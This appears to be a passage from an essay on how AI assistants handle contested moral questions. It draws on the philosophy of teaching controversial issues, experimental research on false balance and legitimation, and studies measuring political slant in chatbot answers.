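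Finnis's defenders can answer that chewing gum has no comparable connection to marriage. But even if Hand's replies succeed, they show only that an argument fails, and reasonable people often accept arguments that fail. Philosophers spend whole careers defending positions that most of their colleagues consider refuted. A test that closed a question whenever one side had the better argument would close a great many questions. But if closing a question takes an argument so good that no able person could reject it, the morality of gay sex stays open for as long as philosophers like Finnis defend the Catholic position.

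In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand applies the same test for whether a moral question is open as he did in 2007. He sorts moral standards into justified ones ("keep your promises"), controversial ones ("do not eat meat") and unjustified ones. His examples of unjustified standards are the bans on masturbation and homosexual acts, and he wants teachers to help pupils see the flaws in arguments for them. An assistant that followed his list would tell a Catholic user that there is no good argument for much of the Church's sexual teaching.

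### How teachers decide

Diana Hess, an education researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, studied how American teachers handle disputed issues. *Controversies about Controversial Issues in Democratic Education* (2004) describes a teacher and Amnesty International member who denied that the death penalty was controversial and taught it as an example of how the United States was out of step with world opinion. Another teacher agreed that globalization was a genuine issue but planned a lesson on sweatshops to win pupils over. He included an article by the clothing company Gap, admitted that it was only a token, and worried that "some right-winger" might do the same in his own classroom.

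Other teachers avoided *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court ruling on abortion, because they held strong views on it. One believed abortion was a sin and doubted she could be fair. Another had volunteered for an abortion-rights group for ten years and couldn't bear to hear her pupils argue for a ban. Hess also found teachers who aimed for balance, including two who treated a topic as open in the classroom whenever it was genuinely controversial outside it.

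The Amnesty member was carefully and sincerely applying something close to the epistemic test, and she reached a conclusion that most Americans would have rejected at the time. Employees of an AI company can do the same thing as sincerely as teachers can.

Hess later developed a stricter version of the social test with Paula McAvoy in *The Political Classroom* (2015). They count a political issue as open when it has "traction in the public sphere," for instance on ballots, in courts and in party platforms. Under this rule, a political party can make a question open but a flat-earther can't. Hess and McAvoy aim to prepare students for the debates they will meet as citizens.

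Calling a question open also commits a teacher to treating it that way. *Engaging controversy in the classroom* (Jordan, 2021) recounts a case from Hess and McAvoy's book in which a teacher asked his class whether American intelligence agencies should use torture, then realized that his choice of readings had steered students toward no. Hess and McAvoy thought he was wrong to steer them after framing the question as open. An assistant makes the same mistake if it promises both sides of a question but writes a weak case for one of them.

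### Four questions under the three tests

Applied to the United States today, the tests give these results:

| Question | Social test | Political test | Epistemic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should slavery be legal? | Settled: no | Settled: no | Settled: no |
| Should same-sex couples be allowed to marry? | Open | Settled: yes, if equal citizenship covers marriage | Settled: yes, if Hand is right about the objections |
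| Is abortion wrong? | Open | Open, unless public values determine the status of a fetus | Open |
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | Nearly settled: no | Open | Open |

The tests differ most on same-sex marriage. In recent years Gallup has found that around 70 percent of Americans support it, which leaves tens of millions who do not. If marriage is one of the rights that equal citizens share, the political test closes the question of whether same-sex marriage should be legal. That would not help the fifteen-year-old who asks whether it would be wrong to have a boyfriend. Hand (2013) doubts that the legal question can be kept separate from the ethical one. *Framing Classroom Discussion of Same-Sex Marriage* argues that the state is involved in marriage to promote valuable relationships, so the case for same-sex marriage depends on an ethical claim about the value of same-sex relationships.

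The political test is harder to apply to abortion than the table suggests. Rawls wrote in a footnote to *Political Liberalism* that any reasonable balance of political values would give women a right to abortion in the first trimester. He later said that the footnote expressed his opinion and was not an argument. A company's policy team will probably struggle to decide whether public values settle the matter if the leading theorist of those values could not say for certain.

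Eating meat is the case where the social test comes closest to closing a question that the other two tests leave open. Only about one American in twenty is a vegetarian, so under the social test an assistant could treat the question as settled and tell a user that eating meat is fine. Hess and McAvoy's version of the test gives a less certain result. Denver voted in 2024 on whether to ban slaughterhouses, and although the ban lost heavily, the vote arguably made at least part of the question open there.

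People disagree about AI assistants partly because they use different tests. Progressive critics rely on the epistemic test when they object to balanced answers about conversion therapy, and on the political test when they say that a gay man's equal standing is not up for debate. Conservative critics mostly rely on the social test, as when they complain that a company has treated a view half the country rejects as common ground. But they don't apply it everywhere. A conservative who believes abortion kills a child doesn't think its morality is open to question just because many people support it.

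Defenders of the even-handed default combine tests of whether a moral question is open. Anthropic asks for reticence where reasonable, informed people disagree, which requires both actual disagreement and reasonable people on each side. OpenAI's 2025 texts drew on all three tests by mentioning human rights violations, valid opposing perspectives and how widely a view is accepted. Those who see neutrality as a moral stance would say that choosing among the tests is a moral decision.

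### When a movement reopens a question

People who disagree about morality can use the social test and get the same result, which is a practical advantage. A Catholic and an atheist, for example, can look at the same poll. But the result depends on who happens to be arguing, which is also a weakness of Hallin's spheres.

Journell, writing in the education magazine Kappan, borrows an example from Hess. When President Roosevelt ordered the imprisonment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, most people accepted the order and the Supreme Court upheld it. People began to question it in the following decades, and by the mid-1970s opinion was moving toward seeing it as immoral. In 1988 Congress approved reparations for the survivors. A teacher who followed the social test would have taught that the order was right, then that it was debatable, and finally that it was wrong.

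A settled question can also become open again. In 2018 Journell argued that teachers could treat same-sex marriage as settled because of *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 ruling that made it legal nationwide. In 2025 Idaho's House of Representatives asked the Supreme Court to overturn that ruling. A campaign in enough state legislatures would give the question enough traction to count as open by Hess and McAvoy's standard, even if no one had thought of a new argument. By the same standard, slavery would become an open question if a large enough movement demanded its return.

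According to Jordan, Hess and McAvoy admit that public traction has limits as a guide and want teachers to use judgment when deciding which issues to present as open. Teachers must then decide which views are reasonable, a question the social test was supposed to avoid.

The rule also suits a classroom better than an assistant. A civics teacher prepares students to vote in one country, so it makes sense to teach that country's disputes. Someone deciding whether to give up meat wants to know the reasons for and against it, and the absence of a national debate is not a reason either way. Assistants also answer people in many countries. Most countries do not let same-sex couples marry, and in some of them hardly anyone in public life argues for it. If an assistant applied the social test country by country, it would tell a gay user in Amsterdam that he should be allowed to marry and a gay user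 in Lagos that he should not.

### Liberal values and who they protect

The political test would give the same answer in Amsterdam and Lagos because it relies on rights, not local opinion. But many people do not accept liberal values as the final word. Someone who believes that God's law comes before individual rights will see the test as a ruling against him. Bertucio, discussing a proposal to teach from a Rawlsian standpoint, argues that educators should treat liberalism as one set of assumptions competing with others. A company could still defend the test by arguing that basic rights have more support around the world than most alternatives.

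Hand objects to the political test for a different reason. According to *Reading Task*, Aldridge's (2026) guide to Hand's 2007 article, Hand thinks the test confuses what the state may force people to do with what schools may teach. What people eat is a private matter, and the government shouldn't force anyone to eat vegetables, but schools still rightly encourage healthy eating. The same reasoning applies to AI assistants, which cannot compel anyone either.

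In *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, Tillson (2023) criticizes the related idea that schools should teach only within limits that politically reasonable citizens accept. He argues that it either has absurd consequences or undermines itself when its supporters try to avoid them. Suppose some citizens support equal rights for everyone but reject evolution. A school that taught only what they accepted would have to drop evolution. It could keep the theory by calling those citizens unreasonable, but then it would be judging them by the evidence rather than by their politics.

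Liberal values are also least helpful when people disagree about who has rights. People can agree to protect everyone's basic liberties and still disagree about whether "everyone" includes a fetus or a pig. American law once excluded enslaved people. The table may therefore label eating meat "open" only because the test was designed for citizens. The label doesn't show that the arguments on each side are equally good.

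### Who judges the reasons

People can use the epistemic test to criticize both public opinion and the law, but someone has to decide which moral reasons are good enough. Dearden saw this problem himself, writing that "serious and mature people" can disagree about whether a question is controversial, with one side thinking the answer is known and the other thinking it is open. He asked whether they should vote or call in experts, or whether it just depends on who has the power to enforce a view, but he did not choose an answer.

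The philosopher David Archard argued that sincere, careful people may never agree on whether a reason is good or bad. Hand replied that careful people are not normally confused, and that they have reached agreement on important questions in most areas of life, including some about which moral reasons are good. Bertucio doubts this, since Americans disagree about abortion, euthanasia and torture because they disagree about the quality of one another's reasons. He concludes that the epistemic test turns into the social test, because the majority of educators, or the loudest of them, will decide what counts as reasonable.

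That conclusion is too strong. Hand can accept lasting disagreement about abortion, since his test leaves such questions open. Judges can also be fallible without merely reporting the majority's opinion. A teacher in 1942 who examined the case for imprisoning Japanese Americans could have found it weak even though nearly everyone around her thought it strong. Bertucio's criticism of Dearden's definition of reason is stronger. If reason means the standards a society has developed so far, it is hard to say that a whole society reasoned badly about morality, as Americans did about forced sterilization.

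Other critics worry about the people applying the test. Cam (2020), in *Directive teaching in the community of moral inquiry*, warns that arguments we find decisive may strike people from other backgrounds as rationalizations of our own customs, and he would start by treating moral standards as controversial. Sowey and Lockrobin, in *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry*, accept that a teacher can share moral beliefs without indoctrinating anyone, but they expect teachers to mistake controversial standards for settled ones. Hand (2020), in *Directing moral inquiry*, rejects both the claim that all moral standards are controversial and the claim that sorting them is too demanding. One drawback of Cam's starting point is that a teacher who followed it strictly would introduce the wrongness of stealing as an open question.

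Tillson suggests requiring agreement among experts before a teacher tries to persuade a class, because most teachers are passing on what others have found out. An assistant is usually in the same position. This test works well for whether smoking causes cancer, but nobody agrees on who the moral experts are. Academic philosophers are one possibility. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about four in five said that first-trimester abortion is permissible in ordinary circumstances, while they were almost evenly split on whether it is permissible to eat meat. The American public is divided on abortion and mostly unconcerned about eating meat. A company that relied on philosophers might therefore treat abortion as settled, even though it divides users more than any other question, and treat eating meat as open, even though few users have ever asked whether it is permissible.

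Dearden noted that for much that is controversial, "it is at least uncontroversial that it is controversial." Most opponents and supporters of abortion would agree that informed people disagree about it, even though each side thinks the other is wrong. Cases like same-sex marriage are more difficult because one side thinks the question is closed and the other thinks it was closed unfairly.

For those cases, Gregory suggests in *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues* that students examine the dispute over framing for themselves. An assistant could do something similar by telling a user that American law and most Americans accept same-sex marriage, that some religious traditions reject it, and that people disagree about whether those objections still deserve a hearing. A gay user might reasonably find even this insulting. Nobody would want the same treatment for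 slavery, so the company would still have to decide which questions should get it.

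## Does presenting a view as one side of a debate legitimize it?

When an assistant tells a gay user that people disagree about same-sex marriage, the answer may do more than insult him. Other users will read similar answers, and some may conclude that the case against same-sex marriage is stronger or more widely accepted than they had thought. Progressive critics call this legitimation, and GLAAD made the charge against Llama 4. The word covers several possible effects:

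- Readers may come to think that a view has better evidence or arguments behind it than it really has.
- They may come to think that more people hold the view, or that holding it is more respectable.
- They may adopt the view themselves.

Winning converts is a possible result of legitimation, not a form of it, but critics often have both in mind. The effects can also occur separately. A mother who reads a balanced article about vaccines might conclude that doctors are divided and vaccinate her children anyway. A man might overestimate how many of his neighbors oppose same-sex marriage without becoming less sure that they are wrong.

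### Levy on invitations as evidence

In *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy defends no-platforming, the practice of keeping people out of public debates because their beliefs are dangerous or unacceptable. He explains how a debate could make a view seem better supported regardless of how it goes.

Levy's argument depends on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good one's evidence for a belief is. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill equally, and one calculates that each owes £34 while the other gets £36. If they are equally good at arithmetic, each should become less confident, although neither has learned anything new about the prices. If the sums are difficult and one friend has a doctorate in mathematics, the other should defer to her. Levy thinks an invitation to speak at a university is also higher-order evidence.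 The audience learns that a credible institution considered the speaker competent and sincere, so a listener who disagrees with the speaker has some reason to doubt his own view.

How much credibility a speaker gains from a venue depends on how selective the venue is. Anyone can stand on a soapbox in Hyde Park, so speaking from one adds none. Levy thinks *Root Cause*, a 2019 documentary that blames root-canal treatment for cancer, gained a little credibility from appearing on Netflix but would have gained none on YouTube, where anyone can post.

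An invitation is still evidence that a speaker is worth hearing, even after her claims are rebutted. Another speaker can refute what a climate skeptic says about warming, but the university still thought the skeptic worth inviting. To discount that evidence, the audience would have to learn something about the invitation itself, for example that she was invited because she is the dean's cousin.

Levy's argument only partly fits AI assistants. When a user asks for the best case for Stalin, the user has chosen the view, so the reply isn't evidence that Stalin deserves a defense. But when a user asks whether same-sex couples should be allowed to marry, the assistant chooses which views to present, and the user can reasonably infer that somebody considers them serious. A published specification strengthens this inference, because a user who knows Anthropic's rule on reticence and gets a balanced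 answer has some evidence that reasonable, informed people hold both views.

Levy starts from views that we know to be false, but a commenter on his essay pointed out that the speakers in the best-known cases deny that their views are known to be false. Levy replied that we don't have to reopen a question whenever someone challenges the answer. This works well for evolution but less well for contested moral questions, because people don't agree on who should decide that a moral question is closed. *Not up for debate*, an article on universities, argues that closing the question wouldn't settle whether to give someone a platform, since there can be epistemic reasons to refuse one on an unsettled issue and to grant one on a settled issue.

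Another commenter suggested that a supporter of open debate could welcome the credibility an invitation gives a view, because audiences would then consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. Levy agreed that this position is coherent, but said that free-speech advocates who want us to listen even to "abhorrent" views don't hold it, because they don't recognize that the invitation counts in a view's favor.

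Levy conceded that a refusal can also generate higher-order evidence, because a speaker turned away by a university can present it as proof that the establishment fears the truth. He saw a risk in granting a hearing too, since creationists have sought debates with well-known scientists just to be able to say that the debates took place. He concluded that whether a hearing or a refusal confers more legitimacy is partly an empirical question, and that the answer might vary by issue.

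### Whether balance makes a view seem better supported

The best-known statistic among critics of false balance comes from Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004). They sampled 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Newspapers have improved since then. McAllister and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise with articles from 2005 to 2019 in five countries and rated about 90 percent as accurate. These counts don't measure what readers concluded from the coverage.

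Derek Koehler's *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016) describes three studies with nearly 800 Americans. Koehler showed participants how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and asked them to estimate the film's overall score on a review site. Some also read excerpts from the most positive and the most negative review, and he told them how he had chosen the excerpts.

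The participants had all the information they needed to discount the excerpts, but they still distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided the critics. The effect sizes were d = 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The largest effect came from the study in which participants had to rate each excerpt, and so had to read it. In that study, the average estimate for the good films was 84 with the excerpts and 89 without them.

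Koehler then ran a study on economics with 393 participants, using statements that a panel of leading economists had already assessed. For example, 93 percent of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2 percent disagreed. Participants who saw the percentages along with one comment from each side perceived less agreement than those who saw only the percentages. They were also less inclined to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. On questions that divided the panel, such as the minimum wage, the comments made little difference.

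Koehler suggests that people don't sufficiently account for how a comment was selected. He cites an older experiment in which people watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard and generalized from him to other guards, despite knowing he was atypical. Two opposed comments may also lead readers to imagine two camps of equal size. If that is the cause, printing comments in proportion to the number of experts on each side should help, and a due-weight rule would require something similar.

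Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 participants to read claims for and against the discredited link between vaccines and autism, claims on only one side, or unrelated information. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates, found that readers of the balanced article were also less likely to intend to vaccinate their future children.

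Other experiments have given weaker results. Koehler's review of earlier work includes a study by Corbett and Durfee in which a dissenting expert's comment had no reliable effect on readers' sense of how certain the science was. In another, by Jensen and Hurley, reading two conflicting articles increased perceived uncertainty on one scientific issue and reduced it on another.

Journalists can try to repair false balance with a weight-of-evidence statement, which says where most experts stand. Imundo (2021), working with David Rapp, tested this in experiments on climate change. Contrarian views lowered readers' estimates of expert agreement even when the consensus view appeared beside them, whether or not the contrarian was an expert. According to Northwestern University (2022), where Rapp works, stating the expert consensus reduced the weight readers gave to climate deniers. But Koehler's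 participants could see exact percentages, and two short comments still skewed their judgments. A weight-of-evidence statement therefore seems to repair false balance only partly.

### Whether it makes a view seem more common or acceptable

Some critics worry more about what readers will think other people believe. Satta, a philosopher who has written about campus protests, says many students recognize that an invitation to speak at a university "normalizes and gives social legitimacy."

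In *Media Platforming and the Normalisation of Extreme Right Views*, political scientists Bolet and Foos (2025) used Sky News recordings to test how interviews affect listeners. They recruited nationally representative samples of 5,062 Australians and 5,482 Britons. Some of the Australians heard Blair Cottrell, a far-right activist, blame crime on "African gangs." Some of the Britons heard Tommy Robinson, who co-founded the English Defence League, call for a travel ban and associate refugees with terrorism and rape. Robinson's interviewer challenged him, but the researchers cut the challenges from the recording for some listeners. The control groups heard a weather report.

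| Effect compared with the weather report | Australia, unchallenged | UK, unchallenged | UK, challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners' own agreement with the activist | Higher (d = 0.16) | Higher (d = 0.18) | No change |
| Share of the public they thought agreed with him | Up 2 to 3 points (d = 0.16) | Up 6 points (d = 0.22) | Up 2 points |

The unchallenged interviews raised listeners' own agreement by 3 to 5 percentage points. A challenge from the interviewer removed this effect, but listeners still slightly overestimated Robinson's support compared with the control group. Those who heard the challenges were also about 9 points less likely to find him respectable than those who heard the unchallenged version. A view can therefore seem more common while the person who voices it seems less respectable, so it is best to measure the two separately.

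Bolet and Foos also told some listeners that the segment came from Sky News and others that it came from the presenter's YouTube channel. They expected Sky's reputation to make the interviews more influential, as Levy's argument would suggest, but it made no difference to agreement or to estimates of public support. They concluded that exposure to the views mattered more than any legitimacy the outlet conferred. This is evidence against Levy's argument, but it isn't decisive. The announcement of the source was brief, and a presenter had chosen to interview the activist in both versions, so the experiment compared more and less prestigious hosts without testing whether being invited at all confers legitimacy.

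The weather report also makes the results hard to apply to AI assistants, because the comparison is between hearing a view and hearing nothing about it. A user who asks an assistant about a view has already heard of it, so the assistant's answer might have less effect.

People's beliefs about what others think can affect what they are willing to say. Shortly before the 2016 presidential election, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, recruited people in strongly Republican states and offered them a bonus for authorizing a donation to an anti-immigration group. Just over half accepted when they expected privacy, but only about a third did when they thought others might find out. The gap disappeared when the researchers first told participants that Donald Trump was certain to win their state. The news seems to have made people more willing to express a view they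 already held.

This experiment supports only part of the case against balanced answers. The researchers told participants how popular Trump was, whereas a balanced answer might not mention popularity. Critics would also have to show that users infer popularity from the format and then speak or act differently.

Perceived norms can also shift in a progressive direction. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes*, surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the 2015 ruling for same-sex marriage. After the ruling, people thought that Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not change. In a separate experiment before the ruling, participants who read that a favorable decision was likely saw more public support for same-sex marriage and also became more supportive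 themselves. The survey is better evidence of the ruling's actual effect, and it shows that an institution can make a view seem more common without changing people's own attitudes.

Legitimizing a view isn't always harmful. In 1958, when very few Americans approved of interracial marriage, a balanced answer might have made it seem more widely accepted than it was, and few people today would call that a harm. Critics who object to legitimizing a view also have to argue that the view is wrong.

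### Whether it wins converts

The evidence that presenting both sides persuades people to adopt a view is weaker. Bolet and Foos cite earlier experiments in which one-sided messages moved opinion more than two-sided ones, and equally strong opposing arguments tended to cancel each other out. An assistant that states both sides equally well should therefore cause little net change in opinion.

The vaccine experiments seem to be an exception, since balanced articles did affect readers' own beliefs and intentions. But most readers presumably already believed that vaccines are safe, and an article with equal amounts of favorable and unfavorable information would tend to pull them toward the middle. The same could happen with a moral question on which nearly everyone agrees. Because nearly everyone already opposes slavery, a well-written case for it has much more room to gain support than a well-written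 case against it.

Research suggests that telling people scientists agree changes their perception of expert agreement more than it changes their own beliefs. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, pooled 43 experiments that tested such messages. The messages had a medium effect on perceived agreement (0.55 on a scale comparable to d) but only a small effect on people's own beliefs (0.12). *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, a critique of one prominent study of consensus messages, cites an attempted partial replication in which they did not influence beliefs about climate change. A balanced format that hides a consensus may therefore also have little effect on what people believe.

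### Experiments with AI systems

A direct test would randomly assign people to read either an AI system's balanced answer to a moral question or its verdict, then measure how well supported, common and acceptable they thought each view was. No such experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, although several come close.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, compared balanced and one-sided answers on 20 issues that depend on values, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Their 7,434 American participants each rated four answers. A balanced answer gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was around 0.75 for answers that took the participant's side and just under 0.5 for answers that took the opposite side. Balanced answers scored 0.68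 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side.

These ratings measure what people thought of the answers, not how the answers affected their opinion of the views. A balanced answer could please both sides and still make a bad view look respectable. The results do show that some people object to balance itself. One participant who read a balanced answer on school vouchers complained that "there are not two sides of this coin." On abortion, approval among people on the conservative side was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for one that agreed with them. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people disapproving of including the other side at all.

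In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss a social issue with a chatbot that opposed their views, reinforced them or stayed balanced, and then with another person. Participants who had faced the opposing chatbot changed their opinions most but trusted the chatbot less. The experiment didn't measure whether balance made a view seem more legitimate. The one-sided chatbots also took sides according to what each user believed, whereas an assistant that took a position on slavery would take the same one with every user. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the researchers could reliably detect only large differences.

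Two other experiments tested chatbots that steer users toward a moral judgment. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants changed their moral judgments after talking with a chatbot designed to shift them, but not after talking with a control chatbot. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice about sacrificing one life to save five influenced people even when it included no argument. If people treat an assistant's unexplained verdict as a reason to agree, they might also treat its decision to list a view as a reason to take that view seriously. That would support Levy, but it would also mean that verdicts provide higher-order evidence too, perhaps more than listing a view does.

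### From factual questions to moral ones

Researchers can show that false balance misleads people about vaccines because they know what the experts think. Koehler could say his participants' judgments were distorted because he knew that 93 percent of the economists agreed. Most moral questions have no comparable figure. If a user reads a balanced answer on abortion and concludes that the arguments are about equally good, we can't say the format misled her unless we already have a view about how good the arguments are.

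Koehler's film studies show that his result extends beyond science, since critics who call a film good are making a value judgment. But participants were estimating the critics' average score, which is a fact. A survey of philosophers could supply a similar figure for ethics, but many users would reject philosophers as judges of abortion, whereas few moviegoers reject critics as judges of films.

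The findings about how common a view seems should transfer better to moral questions. Pollsters can measure how many Americans think abortion is wrong, even though whether it is wrong is a moral question. A clear majority of Americans support same-sex marriage, so a user who reads one paragraph for and one against and infers an even split has made a factual mistake, which an assistant can correct by giving the figure.

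Giving polling figures also has a drawback. Someone in 1958 who learned how few Americans approved of interracial marriage would have understood public opinion more accurately, but might also have become more reluctant to defend such marriages. An assistant that gives polling figures should say that they measure a view's popularity, not the strength of the arguments for it.

Strong convictions may also weaken these effects on moral questions. Koehler chose his topics because participants were unlikely to have firm opinions on them, and he thought people with strong views might more easily dismiss a dissenter. Most users already know what they think about slavery, and two balanced paragraphs probably wouldn't make them doubt it. Someone considering a question for the first time, such as whether parents may select embryos for intelligence, might be easier to influence. However, Bolet and Foos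 found no clear evidence that listeners' prior social attitudes changed the effect of the interviews.

### What refusing a hearing does

Levy's concession about refusals has some experimental support. Worchel and Arnold (1973), in *The Effects of Censorship and Attractiveness of the Censor on Attitude Change*, told students they could not hear a speech because a group had censored it. The students became more eager to hear it, and many shifted toward the position they expected it to defend. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found something similar on a much larger scale. When China blocked Instagram in 2014, many users got software to bypass the block, then used it to reach other forbidden sites.

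An assistant that gives a verdict hasn't censored anyone, so these results apply mainly to refusals. But verdicts can also put off people who disagree with them. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people gave much lower approval ratings to answers that took the opposing side than to balanced ones, and their ratings of trust in the model followed a similar pattern. Conspiracy believers may be among those who would lose trust. PsyPost's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* describes an experiment with 58 people, in which the 23 with strong conspiracy beliefs about climate change trusted such a chatbot more than the others did. This comparison is between groups of people, so it doesn't show how much the believers would have trusted a one-sided chatbot. Their trust also may not be a good thing if they liked the chatbot because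 it made their beliefs look respectable.

Bolet and Foos found no sign that exposure discredits bad ideas, though supporters of open debate sometimes say it does. Listeners who heard the interviewer challenge Robinson were no less likely to agree with him than people who had heard a weather report. They write that critical interviewing can fight such ideas "to a draw" but doesn't defeat them.

An assistant may do better to state a view and rebut it than to omit it or list it without comment. O'Keefe (1999), in *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, pooled the results of many persuasion experiments. Compared with one-sided messages, those that raised and refuted opposing arguments were slightly more persuasive, while those that raised them without refuting them were slightly less so. This suggests that on a settled question such as slavery, an assistant should explain what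 slavery's defenders said and why they were wrong. On an open question, it can't refute one side without giving a verdict, but it can present each side's reply to the other's best argument.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could have people ask an assistant the same moral question and randomly assign each person one of five replies: a balanced answer, a balanced answer with polling figures, a bare verdict, a verdict that explains and rebuts the other side, or a refusal. A control group would ask about something unrelated. The experiment should cover a question that nearly everyone considers settled, such as slavery, one that most people consider open, such as euthanasia, and one whose status people dispute, such as same-sex marriage.

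Afterward, participants would rate the arguments for each view, estimate how many people hold it, and say whether they would think less of a colleague who expressed it. They would also give their own opinion and rate how much they trust the assistant. To see whether refusals increase interest, the researchers could offer everyone further reading and record who chooses material on the rejected view.

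The experiment would have to be large. It would need about 16 ÷ d² people per group, where d is the standardized effect size, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect at the usual significance threshold. An effect of 0.16, the size Bolet and Foos found in Australia, would require about 625 people per group, or 3,750 for six groups on a single question.

The comparison between the balanced answer and the verdict with a rebuttal matters most, because both tell users about the rejected view. If the balanced answer made the view seem much more common or acceptable than the verdict did, critics would be right that the format itself legitimizes the view, beyond any effect of exposure. If both answers legitimized the view about equally but the verdict reduced users' trust in the assistant more, defenders of balance would have the better case. On open questions, higher ratings for an argument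 wouldn't by themselves show that the balanced answer had misled participants, since they might only have learned why other people find the argument convincing.

Researchers should also check whether the effects last. Bolet and Foos corrected the activists' false claims as soon as participants had answered, which was considerate but meant they couldn't measure later effects. An experiment on euthanasia could use only accurate facts, so researchers would have nothing to correct and could question participants again after several weeks.

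## Do assistants lean left on moral questions, and does it change minds?

Most tests of the leading assistants have found that they lean left on political and moral questions. How far they lean depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions and what they count as the center. Whether the lean changes anyone's mind is a separate question, and some of the best evidence on it appeared only in 2026.

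### The Washington Post's test

In mid-2026 The Washington Post asked six models 30 political questions and checked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning ones in one, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The left-only share was 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 percent for Grok 4.3. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab promotes as Christian and conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, presenting both sides in 93 percent of its answers.

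The newspaper had also told the models to write no more than 30 words, to write at a ninth-grade level, and not to give "the essay" a title. A writer on the forum LessWrong reran the test on two of the models and removed these conditions in stages. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
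|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Rerun without any of the writing instructions | 34% | 9% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favor the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favor the right-leaning one. This excludes, for example, the question of whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. The Post had counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would reject it.

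The rerun shows that the 80 percent figure is a poor estimate of what people usually read when they ask ChatGPT about politics. But the word limit can't explain the whole result, because Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words, and when GPT-5.5 gave only one side, it was nearly always the left's.

An assistant can present both sides and still favor one. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagined a model that always gives both sides' arguments but picks the left-wing policy whenever it is asked to choose. To check for this kind of lean, the writer had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the answers by stricter criteria. GPT-5.5 showed some preference for the left in 73 percent of its answers to the mainstream questions, though only 21 percent failed to present the right's arguments seriously. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 30 percent and zero.

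AI judges may have their own political slant. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), models that classified news articles often labeled neutral ones as left-leaning. If the newer judges do the same, the 73 percent figure is too high. The LessWrong writer checked a random sample of the scores by hand, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

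OpenAI's own estimate is very different from these numbers. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* puts the share of all ChatGPT responses with any sign of political bias below 0.01 percent. Most ChatGPT responses are about things like recipes, homework and computer code, so the estimate is compatible with a strong lean in the few that concern political questions such as the death penalty.

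### What Democrats and Republicans perceive

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the answers. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. They saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

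The Democrats' ratings are more telling, because Republicans might call an answer slanted just because they dislike it, while Democrats have no such motive for saying that an answer favors their own side.

Users perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's, which they rated the least slanted. A year later, the Post tested newer models with a different method and again found OpenAI at one end and Google at the other. The two studies' results differ for DeepSeek, whose models users had rated as close to neutral in 2025.

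When the researchers instructed the models to take a neutral stance, users found the answers less biased and of higher quality. Hall warned that an answer that seems neutral to people may still be factually wrong, and that some facts or principles may have to outweigh perceptions of slant. A reader who doubts climate change might rate an accurate answer about it as slanted.

### The moral questions among the political ones

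These tests combine questions about right and wrong with questions that depend largely on evidence, such as whether tariffs do more harm than good. A model may score as left-leaning for reporting economists' findings on tariffs. Conservatives who say assistants treat contested moral views as settled need evidence about the moral questions in particular.

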